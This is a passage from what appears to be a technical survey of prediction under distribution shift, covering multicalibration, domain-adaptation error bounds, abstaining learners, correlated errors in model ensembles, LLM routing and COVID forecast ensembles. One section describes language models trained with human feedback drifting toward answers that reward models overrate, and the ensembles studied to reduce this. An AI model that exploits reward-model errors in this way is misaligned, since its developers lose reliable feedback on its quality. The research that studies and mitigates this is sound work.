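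The guarantee is also a problem for small groups, because consistency allows larger average errors on rare events. Reducing these errors takes more data. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, estimating the average outcome in each of 100 groups to within 0.02, with 95% confidence for all groups at once, takes about 10,400 cases per group. If a group makes up 1% of the training set, the full set must contain about a million cases.

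Collecting more training data doesn't help with a region that has zero probability under the training distribution P. The consistency condition multiplies the average error in a region by the region's probability, so any prediction there satisfies it. If 20% of deployment cases fall in such a region and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, these cases alone can make the self-assessed payoff wrong by up to 0.2.

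### When the relation between input and outcome changes

Consistency on groups of inputs does not protect against concept shift. If the payoff of a in R1 drops from 0.8 to 0.3, the ensemble that was consistent on both regions still recommends a there. If the regions are equally common, its average payoff is 0.4, which is below both its own estimate of 0.65 and the 0.5 from always choosing b.

Whether a change counts as concept shift can depend on what the builder records. If the data do not include each case's region, a move from R1 to R2 looks like a drop in the payoff of a from 0.6 to 0.44 for the same inputs. Wu and colleagues name missing variables as one reason concept shift is common in tabular data.

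Multicalibration extends to such cases if the weighting functions can depend on outcomes as well as inputs. Suppose the class contains the joint density ratio of inputs and outcomes for every Q under consideration. Then, under each Q, the predictor's squared error is within 2√α of the best achievable by relabeling its values, which means replacing every prediction of, say, 0.6 with some other number. This is much weaker than being close to the best predictor for each Q. A predictor that always returns the average outcome meets the condition as long as that average stays the same, but it can't tell cases apart.

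The class of weighting functions also cannot be arbitrarily large. The true average outcome for each input always satisfies the condition when the weights depend only on inputs, but there may be no predictor that satisfies it when they depend on outcomes. For example, if the outcome itself is one of the weights, the predictor would have to match every outcome exactly, which is impossible when outcomes are noisy. The builder therefore has to assume that something stays stable. One way is to collect training data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and look for a predictor that is calibrated in each of them. It will then also be calibrated for any mixture of these environments, but the guarantee doesn't cover an environment where inputs and outcomes are related in a new way.

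### Multicalibration in production

Multicalibration is already efficient enough for large systems. In *MCGRAD*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe an algorithm that corrects hundreds of models at Meta and produces more than a million predictions per second. They found that many engineers struggled to say which groups a model should be calibrated on, so MCGrad needs only a list of features. It fits decision trees to the original model's errors, using the model's prediction as an additional feature, and repeats this with the corrected predictions. It stops when the loss on held-out data no longer falls. If the first round increases that loss, it leaves the original model unchanged.

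On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the worst calibration error over a very large collection of groups by 56% on average, compared with 12% and 1% for two earlier multicalibration methods. On a short list of groups specified in advance, MCGrad reduced the worst error by 54% and the better earlier method reduced it by 51%. MCGrad's correction took about 20 microseconds per prediction regardless of the number of groups, while the earlier methods took more than a millisecond with 1,000 groups.

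In live tests, MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of 27 production models. Platt scaling is a standard method that adjusts a model's scores with two fitted numbers. On a second platform, Tax and colleagues compared models with and without MCGrad, using log loss to measure the accuracy of predicted probabilities. MCGrad improved log loss for 88.7% of 120 models and, in a later period, for 80.3% of 65 models.

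Calibration error rose by at least 7.6% in the worst-affected tenth of the 120 models. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models with the worst results and traced most of the problems to engineers' mistakes in setting up the data. In some cases, the training and test sets clearly came from different populations. The stopping rule cannot prevent such failures, because the held-out data come from the same source as the data used for the correction. Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad may make predictions worse after a concept shift, and leave robustness to broader kinds of shift for future research.

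MCGrad also handles only yes-or-no outcomes. The ensembles for decisions need predictions for a list of payoffs, with events that depend on the recommended actions, so a builder would have to extend MCGrad to use it for them.

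## What can be promised without labels from deployment

Correcting a predictor on chosen groups protects it only against shifts that those groups capture. The builder can do more after deployment, because new inputs, such as a hospital's scans, usually arrive long before their outcomes. Ben-David and colleagues proved the most widely known bound on the error rate under Q for this situation, and Redko and colleagues survey the work that followed.

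### A bound with three terms

Suppose outcomes are yes or no, and the builder picks a predictor h from some class, such as all linear rules or a short list of finished models. Let h* be the member of the class with the smallest sum of error rates under P and Q, and call that sum λ. The builder does not need to know which member h* is. The derivation takes three steps:

error of h under Q
≤ error of h* under Q + disagreement of h and h* under Q
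≤ error of h* under Q + disagreement of h and h* under P + D
≤ error of h* under Q + error of h* under P + error of h under P + D.

The first step holds because wherever h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. In the second, D is the largest difference between P and Q in the disagreement rate of any two members of the class. The third holds because whenever two predictors disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The two errors of h* add up to λ, so

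error under Q ≤ error under P + D + λ.

Take the two camera systems from earlier, now as detectors that decide whether an image shows a pedestrian. System A errs on 2% of daytime images and 40% of night images, and system B on 6% and 10%. Night scenes make up 5% of images under P and half under Q. If the two never err on the same image, they disagree on 8% of daytime images and 50% of night images. That gives 10.1% under P and 29% under Q, so D is 0.189. B has the smaller sum of error rates, 0.062 + 0.08, so λ is 0.142. For A the bound is

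0.039 + 0.189 + 0.142 = 0.37,

while its actual error rate under Q is 0.21. For B the bound is 0.393 and the actual rate 0.08. Since D and λ are the same for every member of the class, the bound always ranks predictors by their error under P, so it cannot correct the wrong choice of A.

The builder can estimate D without labels from deployment. With two finished models, the builder runs both on training and deployment images and counts how often they disagree on each set. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 images from each distribution are enough to estimate D to within 0.03 with 95% confidence. For an infinite class of models, the builder can train a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs, and the better it separates them, the larger D is. The margin for sampling error then depends on the class's VC dimension, a standard measure of its flexibility. In the version of the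 bound that Redko and colleagues give, this margin still adds 0.20 for a class of VC dimension 10 with 100,000 inputs from each distribution.

λ is the term that nobody can estimate without deployment labels or further assumptions, because it includes an error rate under Q. In the camera example, a builder who assumes covariate shift can estimate that rate by reweighting the training images, but cannot confirm the assumption with unlabelled images.

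### Two worlds with the same data

If D and λ are both small, the bound guarantees a low error rate in deployment for any predictor that does well under P. Ben-David and colleagues proved that it is not enough for only one of them to be small, even if the relation between input and outcome stays the same (covariate shift). For a wide range of classes, any learning method and any amount of data, there is a problem that meets these conditions and on which the method, with probability at least one half, errs in at least half of deployment cases.

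An example that Redko and colleagues describe shows why a small D is not enough. In the version here, training inputs are the odd numbers from 1 to 100 and deployment inputs are the even ones, all equally likely. The class consists of threshold rules, which predict 1 below a cutoff and 0 at or above it.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … | 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurs in | training | deployment | training | deployment | … | training | deployment |
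| Outcome in world A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome in world B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … | 0 | 1 |

Two threshold rules disagree only on the numbers between their cuts. In any such stretch, the counts of odd and even numbers differ by at most one, so D is only 1/50. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because each number has one fixed outcome wherever it occurs. The learner receives the same labelled odd numbers and the same unlabelled even numbers in both worlds, so it must return the same predictor. The outcome for every even number is 0 in world A and 1 in world B, so the predictor's error rates on even numbers in the two worlds add up to 100%, and in at least one world it is wrong at least half of the time. The two worlds differ in λ. In world A, the rule "always 0" makes no errors under either distribution, so λ is 0. In world B, moving the cut to get more even numbers right gets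 at least as many more odd numbers wrong, so λ is 1.

A small λ is not enough either. Suppose the only training input is 1, with outcome 1, and the only deployment input is 2. If the outcome at 2 is also 1, a cut at 3 is correct on both inputs. If it is 0, a cut at 2 is correct on both. So λ is 0 either way, but without the outcome at 2, the learner has no basis for choosing between the cuts. This time the problem is the distance D, which is 1.

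Assuming covariate shift therefore helps less than its popularity suggests. As Redko and colleagues point out, it cannot replace either of the other two conditions, and it is redundant when both hold. It becomes useful when combined with overlap, such as a known bound on the density ratio, which neither construction has.

*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a learned representation can reduce D by mapping training and deployment inputs to similar features. In the table, a representation that treats 1 and 2 as the same input, 3 and 4 as the same, and so on, reduces D to zero, but in world B, λ remains 1 and the predictor is as wrong as before.

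Weighting the training cases to resemble Q can also go wrong. In another example from the survey, training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9. All deployment inputs lie above 0.9. The best cut on the training data is 0.7, which errs only on inputs above 0.9. Under covariate shift, it therefore errs on every deployment case. Weighting moves the cut to 1 and removes all deployment errors. But if outcomes above 0.9 are now 0, the weighted rule errs on every deployment case and the unweighted rule on none. The builder has the same data in both cases.

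### What unlabelled inputs can settle

Inputs without outcomes still help when several rules fit the training data about equally well but err on different inputs. Suppose training cases fall equally often on three points in a row, with outcomes 1, 0 and 1, and the builder must choose a rule with a single cut that predicts 1 on one side and 0 on the other. No such rule fits all three points. Deployment cases fall equally often on either the first two points or the last two. This shift is mild, since no point is more than 1.5 times as common as in training. Yet if the builder doesn't know which two points will occur, any rule they choose errs on at least half of the cases in one of the two situations, however large the labelled sample. A few deployment inputs are enough to show which situation holds and therefore which rule to choose.

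Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, argue that bounds based on the distance between the training and deployment distributions are often too pessimistic, because many models work well on data very different from their training data. They instead assume that some simplified description of the inputs links the two distributions. This description must keep the information needed for the best possible prediction on the training data and place every deployment case close to some training case, and neighbouring cases under it must have the same correct answer.

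In their illustration, each case has two measurements, and one would be enough if the builder knew which. In the easiest situation, only one measurement separates the outcomes in the training data, so the builder can choose it from those data alone. In another, both separate the outcomes, but the deployment cases lie far from all training cases on one measurement, so the builder can rule that one out using unlabelled inputs. In the hardest, both measurements look equally good on all available data but lead to different predictions for the new cases. The builder then needs outcomes from deployment to choose between them, though a few are enough. The first two situations come with guarantees for large samples even when P and Q don't overlap at all. But the guarantees depend on the assumed link, and without labels the builder cannot check that neighbouring cases call for the same answer.

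### Certifying the whole predictor or refusing

A learner can keep a guarantee by reserving the right to refuse. In testable learning with distribution shift, it receives labelled training cases and unlabelled deployment inputs, and either returns a predictor or rejects the task. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended this framework from yes-or-no outcomes to numerical ones. They measure loss by the root of the mean squared error and require two things, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

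- If the learner accepts, its predictor's loss under Q is at most the smallest loss of any member of the class under P, plus λ, plus ε.
- If the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, the learner accepts.

The guarantee no longer includes the distance D because the learner tests for it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues approximate neural networks by weighted sums of features. The difference between two such sums is itself a weighted sum of the same features, and its mean square depends on the inputs only through the average product of each pair of features. The learner compares these averages between training and deployment inputs. If they match closely enough, no two such sums can differ much more under Q than under P, and the second step of the earlier derivation needs only this.

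Suppose there is a single feature x and every rule has the form v·x. The mean squared difference between two rules, v·x and v′·x, is then (v − v′)² times the average of x². If that average is 1 under P and 1.02 under Q, the mean squared difference grows by 2% from P to Q for any pair of rules, and the test can pass. If the average is 4 under Q, the test fails, even when the outcome is exactly 3x everywhere and the learner has found this rule.

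The framework's main weakness is its handling of such harmless shifts. It guarantees acceptance only when the input distributions are equal, so a method that rejected after every detectable shift would still satisfy the definition. Acceptance also guarantees less than it seems to, because the bound still includes λ. If the learner accepted in world B of the table, the certificate would be correct but would allow an error rate of 100%.

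The framework makes no assumption about the deployment inputs, but outcomes must be bounded, or at least not too extreme, in both training and deployment. The training inputs must also meet certain conditions, such as extreme values being sufficiently rare. Earlier results for yes-or-no outcomes also required that training inputs not be concentrated in thin slices of the input space.

Computing time grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and with 1/ε when the network has one hidden layer of sigmoid units (a smooth S-shaped function) and the training inputs are bounded and meet a further technical condition. For general networks whose units respond smoothly, it grows like 2 to the power k√k·2^(t−1)/ε, where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer and t is the depth. That exponent is about 630 for ten units, depth two and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.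 The efficient guarantee therefore does not cover the deep networks that most people would want to certify.

### Refusing single inputs

A predictor can answer most cases and abstain on the rest, which is less wasteful than rejecting a whole deployment because part of it looks unfamiliar. A predictor that never answers makes no errors, so a useful guarantee must limit abstentions as well as errors.

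Goldwasser and colleagues proposed such a guarantee in 2020, which they called PQ-learning. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, restate it as follows. For any P and Q, with high probability, the predictor gives a wrong answer on at most a share ε of cases under Q and abstains on at most a share ε of cases under P. It may seem odd to limit refusals under P when the predictor will be used on Q. But if P and Q don't overlap, the training data may contain nothing about the new cases, and no method could promise to answer them. The limit under P still implies one under Q:

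refusals under Q ≤ ε + total variation distance between P and Q,

where the total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that P and Q assign to any set of inputs. For the camera's images this distance is 0.45, so with ε = 0.01 such a predictor would abstain on at most 46% of deployment images.

The method of Goldwasser and colleagues first trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches for other classifiers that agree with the first on the training data but disagree with it on many deployment inputs, and it abstains on the inputs where they disagree. This search is hard because it requires a learner that can handle arbitrary label errors.

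Kalai and Kanade reduce this requirement with an algorithm that trains classifiers to tell deployment inputs from training inputs and abstains on inputs that clearly come from deployment. It does this separately for the cases predicted 0 and the cases predicted 1. Their small example shows why the split is necessary. Each rule is a line through the centre of a plane that predicts 1 on one side and 0 on the other. The training inputs are two opposite points, u and −u, and deployment adds another opposite pair, v and −v, whose outcomes the labels of u and −u do not determine. No line through the centre can put u and −u on one side and v and −v on the other. Among points with the same predicted outcome, there is only one from each pair, and a line can separate those two.

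Their algorithm needs only a learner that tolerates noise in one direction. Such a learner almost never raises a false alarm and, within that limit, catches as many cases as it can. They consider this learner easy to build from standard classifiers. They also prove that PQ-learning is exactly as hard as this one-sided problem, so it is probably harder than ordinary learning without noise. An efficient method for PQ-learning even rules as simple as "A and B and not C" would solve a long-open problem in learning theory.

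The guarantee assumes that some rule in the class is correct on every case under both P and Q, which amounts to setting λ to zero. In the two-input example, this assumption holds and the learner correctly abstains on 2. In world B of the table, the assumption fails. The only threshold rules that fit the training data predict 0 everywhere, so the learner finds no alternative and wrongly predicts 0 for every even number.

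Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, make the same assumption and prove a stronger guarantee, that every answer the learner gives is correct. Their learner answers only where all rules in the class that fit the training data agree. The true rule is one of them, so their shared answer must be right. Where two of them disagree, either could be the true rule, so no learner could guarantee its answer. Therefore, no other learner with the same guarantee can answer more inputs. The guarantee holds for each input separately, so the learner doesn't need a sample from Q, and Q may change over time.

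The refusal rate does depend on Q. Suppose the true rule is a cut at 0.5 and the builder has 100 training cases spread evenly at random between 0 and 1. The learner abstains only in the gap between the highest input with outcome 1 and the lowest with outcome 0. This gap averages about 0.02, so the learner refuses roughly 2% of cases under P. If deployment inputs are instead spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, it refuses about 20%. Balcan and colleagues capture this dependence with a disagreement coefficient, which takes the share of deployment cases on which nearly correct rules disagree and divides it by the error rate allowed to those rules under P. With high probability, the refusal rate under Q is at most this coefficient times a tolerance that falls as the training sample grows.

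If deployment inputs all lie between 2 and 3, the learner abstains on none of them, even though no training input resembles them. Every cut that fits the data predicts 0 there. That prediction is correct if the true rule is a cut, but the data don't show whether it is.

A more flexible class makes the assumption more likely to hold, but it also makes the learner abstain more often. If the class can fit either outcome at a new input without changing its predictions on the training data, as a large neural network often can, the learner abstains on nearly every new input. If no rule is perfect, Balcan and colleagues let the learner answer only when all rules with at most a chosen error rate on the training data agree. The answer then matches every such rule but may still differ from the outcome.

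To check a single input, the learner must find out whether one rule fits the training data plus outcome 0 at that input and another fits the same data plus outcome 1. For linear rules, the builder can do this with standard optimization software. Balcan and colleagues leave open how to do it efficiently for neural networks.

### What this means for an ensemble

The argument about the two worlds also applies to an ensemble, because combining models adds no information about outcomes where none of the models provides any. The ensemble's members, weights and way of choosing between members all come from the labelled training cases and the unlabelled inputs, which are the same in both worlds. The ensemble therefore gives the same answers in both worlds however its models are combined, and its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%.

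Combining does help when the information is spread across the models. In the example with three points in a row, no rule with a single cut fits all three. But one rule fits the first two points, another fits the last two, and an ensemble that predicts 1 whenever either rule does is correct on all three. Building this ensemble would not require knowing which points occur in deployment, because the training data contained every outcome.

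Unlabelled inputs can also show which model to use for which inputs. Redko and colleagues report a result by Mansour and colleagues on models trained on different sources and used on a mixture of them. Suppose all inputs from one source have outcome 0 and all inputs from another have outcome 1. The first model always predicts 0 and the second always predicts 1, so each is perfect on its own source. If Q is an even mixture of the two sources and an ensemble gives the first model a fixed weight w, the ensemble predicts 1 − w for every input. Its error is 1 − w on the first source and w on the second, which averages ½ for any w.

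Mansour and colleagues instead weight each model, for each input, in proportion to how likely its source is to have produced that input. The ensemble then uses the right model on each half and makes no errors. In general, if each model's loss on its own source is at most ε, the ensemble's loss on the mixture is at most ε. A later bound also covers deployment distributions that are not mixtures of the sources, but it grows with their distance from such a mixture and guarantees nothing for inputs that no source ever produced.

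For the decision ensembles of Globus Harris and colleagues, a certificate on squared error would be enough in principle. If each of the d payoff predictions has a root-mean-square error of at most e under Q, then the estimated payoff of any policy is off by at most d·e on average. By the same three steps as in the black-box method, the ensemble earns at most 2·d·e less than any given policy. But e includes the randomness of the payoffs themselves. If two payoffs each vary unpredictably by 0.3 around their averages, this bound is at least 1.2, which is useless for payoffs between 0 and 1. A driver who gets no prediction still has to take some route, so abstaining helps only if there is a fallback that is acceptable without a prediction, such as a human decision or an action with a known payoff.

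Balcan and colleagues' guarantee requires agreement among all rules that fit the data, and an ensemble contains only a few of them, so agreement among its members does not show that an answer is safe. Suppose the highest training input with outcome 1 is 0.49 and the lowest with outcome 0 is 0.51. Five models might place their cuts between 0.498 and 0.502 and agree that an input of 0.493 has outcome 1. A cut at 0.492 fits the data just as well and gives 0. To learn from agreement, the builder has to search for a rule that fits the data but disagrees, as Goldwasser and colleagues' method does, instead of counting the votes of five models trained in the usual way.

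## Why models trained on the same data fail together

Averaging is the most common way to combine predictors, but it helps less when their errors are correlated. Models trained on the same data tend to make correlated errors, and a distribution shift can make them all wrong in the same direction.

### What averaging removes

Suppose M models predict a number. Each model's error has mean zero and variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all variances and covariances, which here means M variances of σ² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by M divides its variance by M², so

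variance of the average error = (Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²) / M² = σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

With ten models and a correlation of 0.2, the average has 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 times the variance of one model. With a correlation of 0.8, it has 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82 times the variance, about the same as averaging 1.2 independent models. Adding more models hardly helps, because even an infinite number would leave 80% of the variance.

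Now suppose all the errors have the same mean b instead of zero. The average error then also has mean b, and

mean squared error of the average = b² + σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

Averaging does not reduce a bias that all members share, because b² does not depend on the number of models. For example, ten unbiased models with σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2 each have a mean squared error of 0.01, and their average has an error of 0.0028. If a shift gives every model a bias of 0.1, these errors rise to 0.02 and 0.0128. Averaging then removes only 36% of the error, or 7% if the bias is 0.3.

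Disagreement between models does not reveal the errors they share. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses the identity that, for two models, the squared error of their average equals the mean of their squared errors minus a quarter of the mean squared difference between their predictions. Averaging therefore helps only to the extent that the models disagree, and a shared bias cancels out of the difference between their predictions.

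Eaton and colleagues also prove that common training methods produce models that nearly agree. Suppose two teams work separately with data from P, and each trains k models by the same procedure and combines them by linear regression. The expected squared difference between the two ensembles is at most four times the drop in expected error that a team would get by using 2k models instead of k. If doubling k lowers the error from 0.1 to 0.0975, the difference is at most 0.01, so averaging the two ensembles would reduce the error by at most 0.0025. The bound holds even if the ensembles are inaccurate. Because squared differences are never negative, if no input is more than three times as common under Q as under P, averaging still reduces the error by at most 0.0075 after the shift.

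### Where a shared bias comes from

In the two-action example, any model that learns well from P without knowing the region predicts about 0.6 for action a, whatever its internal design. All such models therefore make the same overestimate of 0.16 once 90% of cases lie in R2.

Image classifiers can share a bias for a similar reason. In the Waterbirds dataset, most training photos of waterbirds have water in the background and most photos of landbirds have land, so the background predicts the label almost as well as the bird does. Networks that start from different random weights can all learn to use the background. They then make the same mistake on landbirds photographed over water, classifying them as waterbirds.

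Deep ensembles average the predictions of several networks that differ mainly in their random starting values. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that these ensembles usually handled corrupted images better than other methods, but that their accuracy and confidence estimates still got worse as the corruption increased. In 2022, Abe and colleagues found that a single larger network could provide much of the same benefit. Later work has looked more closely at which members to combine and how often their errors coincide.

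### Combining models that use different features

Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, combined two deliberately different models. The standard model is trained in the usual way. The robust model is trained in a way that discourages it from using misleading features such as the background, which usually makes it less accurate under P and more accurate under Q. They rescaled each model's confidence so that its average matched the model's accuracy on data from P, then averaged the two models' predicted probabilities. The method uses no data from Q.

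Their analysis can be simplified using odds. Suppose a photo shows a waterbird on water. The robust model gives odds of 3 to 1 for "waterbird" because of the bird's shape, and the standard model gives 9 to 1 because of the background. If the two kinds of evidence are independent given the answer, and both answers are equally common, the best combination multiplies the odds, giving 27 to 1. If the background is missing, a standard model with no evidence gives 1 to 1, so the ensemble's odds are 3 to 1, the same as the robust model's. If the background is land, the standard model gives 1 to 9, so the ensemble's odds are 1 to 3 and its answer is wrong, although the robust model alone would have been right.

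The rescaling matters when the misleading evidence is weak. If the background favors "landbird" at 2 to 1, the combined odds are 3 to 2 for "waterbird". If an overconfident standard model puts the background evidence at 4 to 1, the combined odds become 4 to 3 for "landbird".

Kumar and colleagues prove that, under these independence and calibration assumptions, the ensemble is at least as accurate as either model when the misleading features are missing or weaker under Q. When the features point to the opposite answer, the ensemble's accuracy lies between theirs. Their experimental results were consistent with this for both natural and artificial shifts. The natural shifts included satellite images from new regions, unfamiliar animal species and photos in place of sketches. The artificial shifts reversed a feature, such as by showing landbirds over water.

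| Average accuracy | Data from P | 11 natural shifts | 3 reversed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7% | 65.2% | about 61% |
| Robust model | 86.8% | 72.3% | about 83% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% | about 75% |

(The last column follows from the reported averages and counts only the group of cases on which each method does worst.)

The ensemble also outperformed pairs of two standard or two robust models, as one would expect if its advantage comes from combining models that use different features. Choosing the two models' weights to maximize accuracy on data from P lowered average accuracy under Q. Over all 14 shifts, the ensembles with tuned weights averaged 72.1% under Q, compared with 74.7% for the calibrated ensembles, although both were about equally accurate under P. Tuning on P favours the standard model wherever the misleading feature helps under P, so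 some methods choose weights for a range of possible shifts instead.

### Shared errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. The study used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the agreement, since two models that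 both gave the right answer would then count as sharing an error.

Some wrong options are also more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they calculated the expected agreement from the pair's error rates and how often the other 36 models agreed on a wrong answer to the same question. They then measured the excess agreement on a scale where 0 means no more than expected and 1 is the maximum.

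Tieman and Markou also estimated how similar two models were from their answers to open-ended prompts. Two texts share many patterns if a compression program can store them together in little more space than one of them alone. After they removed the similarity due only to character frequencies, the excess was 0.167 for the most similar group of pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity of meaning alone made almost no difference. A builder could therefore use ordinary text to look for models that fail together less often, although they studied only pairs and did not test whether ensembles chosen this way perform better. Their correction also leaves out some shared errors that matter to an ensemble, because a majority vote fails whenever most members choose the same wrong option, even one that any model would be likely to choose.

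In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark study, the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. This is weak evidence for the paper's claim that the models collectively know the answers, because if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. The comparison between the majority vote and the best model slightly favors the single model, because using it requires knowing in advance which model is best.

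### Choosing one language model for each question

A router sends each question to one of several language models before any of them answers, so it can benefit from a model that is right where most are wrong. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods using 33 models and 21 datasets. Several, including a commercial router, did not reliably outperform the best single model, which Li and colleagues chose after seeing the results.

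*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports average scores on this benchmark for 20 small models. Choosing a model at random gives 48.79, the best single model gives 68.01, and the best router gives 71.94. Choosing the best model for each dataset would give 73.10, and choosing a correct model for each question whenever there is one would give 91.64. The routers' scores are close to what they would get by recognizing only which dataset each question comes from. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) also found that the top methods among the 21 it compared had very similar accuracy on five benchmarks, and that a simple nearest-neighbour router performed about as well as more elaborate ones.

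This kind of router turns each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. It finds the closest training questions and picks the model that did best on them. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026), over 95% of the 100 closest training questions came from the same dataset as the new question when that dataset was in the training data.

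Torti and colleagues then left out one source dataset at a time, training the router on the others and testing it on the one left out. They used two benchmarks, RouterBench (34,771 questions from seven sources) and SPROUT (43,887 from six). The score is the quality of the answer minus a penalty for cost, averaged over 13 penalty sizes.

| Score on left-out sources | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
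| Best single model on the training sources | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Nearest neighbours, embedding by meaning | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Weighted sources, embedding by meaning | 0.7006 | 0.7603 |
| Nearest neighbours, hidden state | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
| Weighted sources, hidden state | 0.7157 | 0.7767 |

The ordinary nearest-neighbour router did no better than always using one model. When a question's own source is missing, about 80% of its neighbours come from just one other source. That source is often similar in topic or format, but it is rarely the best one for predicting which model will do well. The second method estimates how likely the question is to come from each training source and uses those probabilities to weight the models' average results on each source. This resembles how Mansour and colleagues weight models from different sources.

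Torti and colleagues got more consistent gains by replacing the embedding with the internal state of a language model partway through processing the question. They chose which layer to use after exploring results on RouterBench, so SPROUT, where the gains were smaller, is probably the fairer test.

*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes another router, which learns only from the results of the models it chooses. On three unseen tasks, it averaged 66.08%, compared with 64.50% for always using the largest model. Two earlier routers scored 44.55% and 52.45%. The router's developers took these measurements themselves, and the largest model still did best on two of the tasks.

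### When the ensemble itself moves the data

Training a language model on human feedback often involves a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The language model then learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Its answers gradually move away from the ones people rated and towards ones that the reward model overrates.

Averaging several reward models reduces only the errors they do not share. Suppose 100 candidate answers are equally good, and each reward model's errors on them follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5, so a single model overrates its top-rated answer by about that much. Averaging ten models reduces the standard deviation to √0.28 ≈ 0.53 if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, and the top-rated answer is then overrated by about 1.3. If the correlation is 0.8,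 the standard deviation falls only to √0.82 ≈ 0.91, and the top-rated answer is overrated by about 2.3.

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested more cautious ways of combining reward models, including using the lowest prediction of any member and subtracting a penalty when members disagreed. Both greatly reduced the problem in experiments where a larger reward model stood in for human raters. The same year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced but did not eliminate it. Reward models with separate pretraining made better ensembles than ones that differed only in the final stage of training, but all of them still shared some errors, such as overrating answers formatted as lists, which a penalty for disagreement cannot remove.

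Ramé and colleagues proposed an alternative that needs less computation in 2024. They merged several reward models into one by averaging their parameters, which works only if the models are similar enough, usually because they share the same pretraining. The method therefore loses much of the variety that helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Shared errors also affect language models that grade other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. The grader consistently overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their errors as correct whenever it made the same ones.

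Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, point out that an attacker who chooses inputs to cause mistakes may only need to fool one member of an ensemble badly enough to change the average. Using the median instead limits the influence of any single member, but it offers less protection when the same input fools most of them. This can happen because inputs designed to fool one image classifier often fool others.

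### Weights fitted to past forecasts

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths from many teams and combined them for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes two problems the Hub faced. Some forecasts were wildly wrong because of software errors or anomalies in the data, and some teams went from being among the best to being among the worst within a few weeks.

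The first problem led the Hub to switch from the mean to the median in July 2020. If four teams forecast 90, 100, 110 and 10,000 deaths, the mean is 2,575 and the median is 105. The second problem made it hard to decide how much weight to give each team. Ray and colleagues compared an untrained median, which gives every team equal weight, with trained ensembles, which give more weight to teams with better recent scores. They chose the methods for the final test by 3 May 2021, left them unchanged and scored them on new forecasts until March 2022.

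Ray and colleagues concluded that the untrained median was a good choice when the ranking of the teams was unstable, and that weights could help when some teams had a stable record. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) reported in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* that trained ensembles did well for deaths but less well for cases. The Hub began using a trained ensemble for deaths in November 2021. Sometimes no choice of weights could make the forecasts reliable enough. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports that the Hub removed case forecasts for more than one week ahead from its main ensemble in September 2021 because they had become unreliable.

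Frutos and colleagues made the same comparison for hospital admissions during three influenza seasons. They weighted each team by its performance over the previous two, four or six weeks. The table shows the errors of some of the national forecasts relative to the untrained median, so values below 1 are better.

| Ensemble | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained median | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
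| Weighted median, past six weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Weighted mean, past six weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Weighted mean, past two weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

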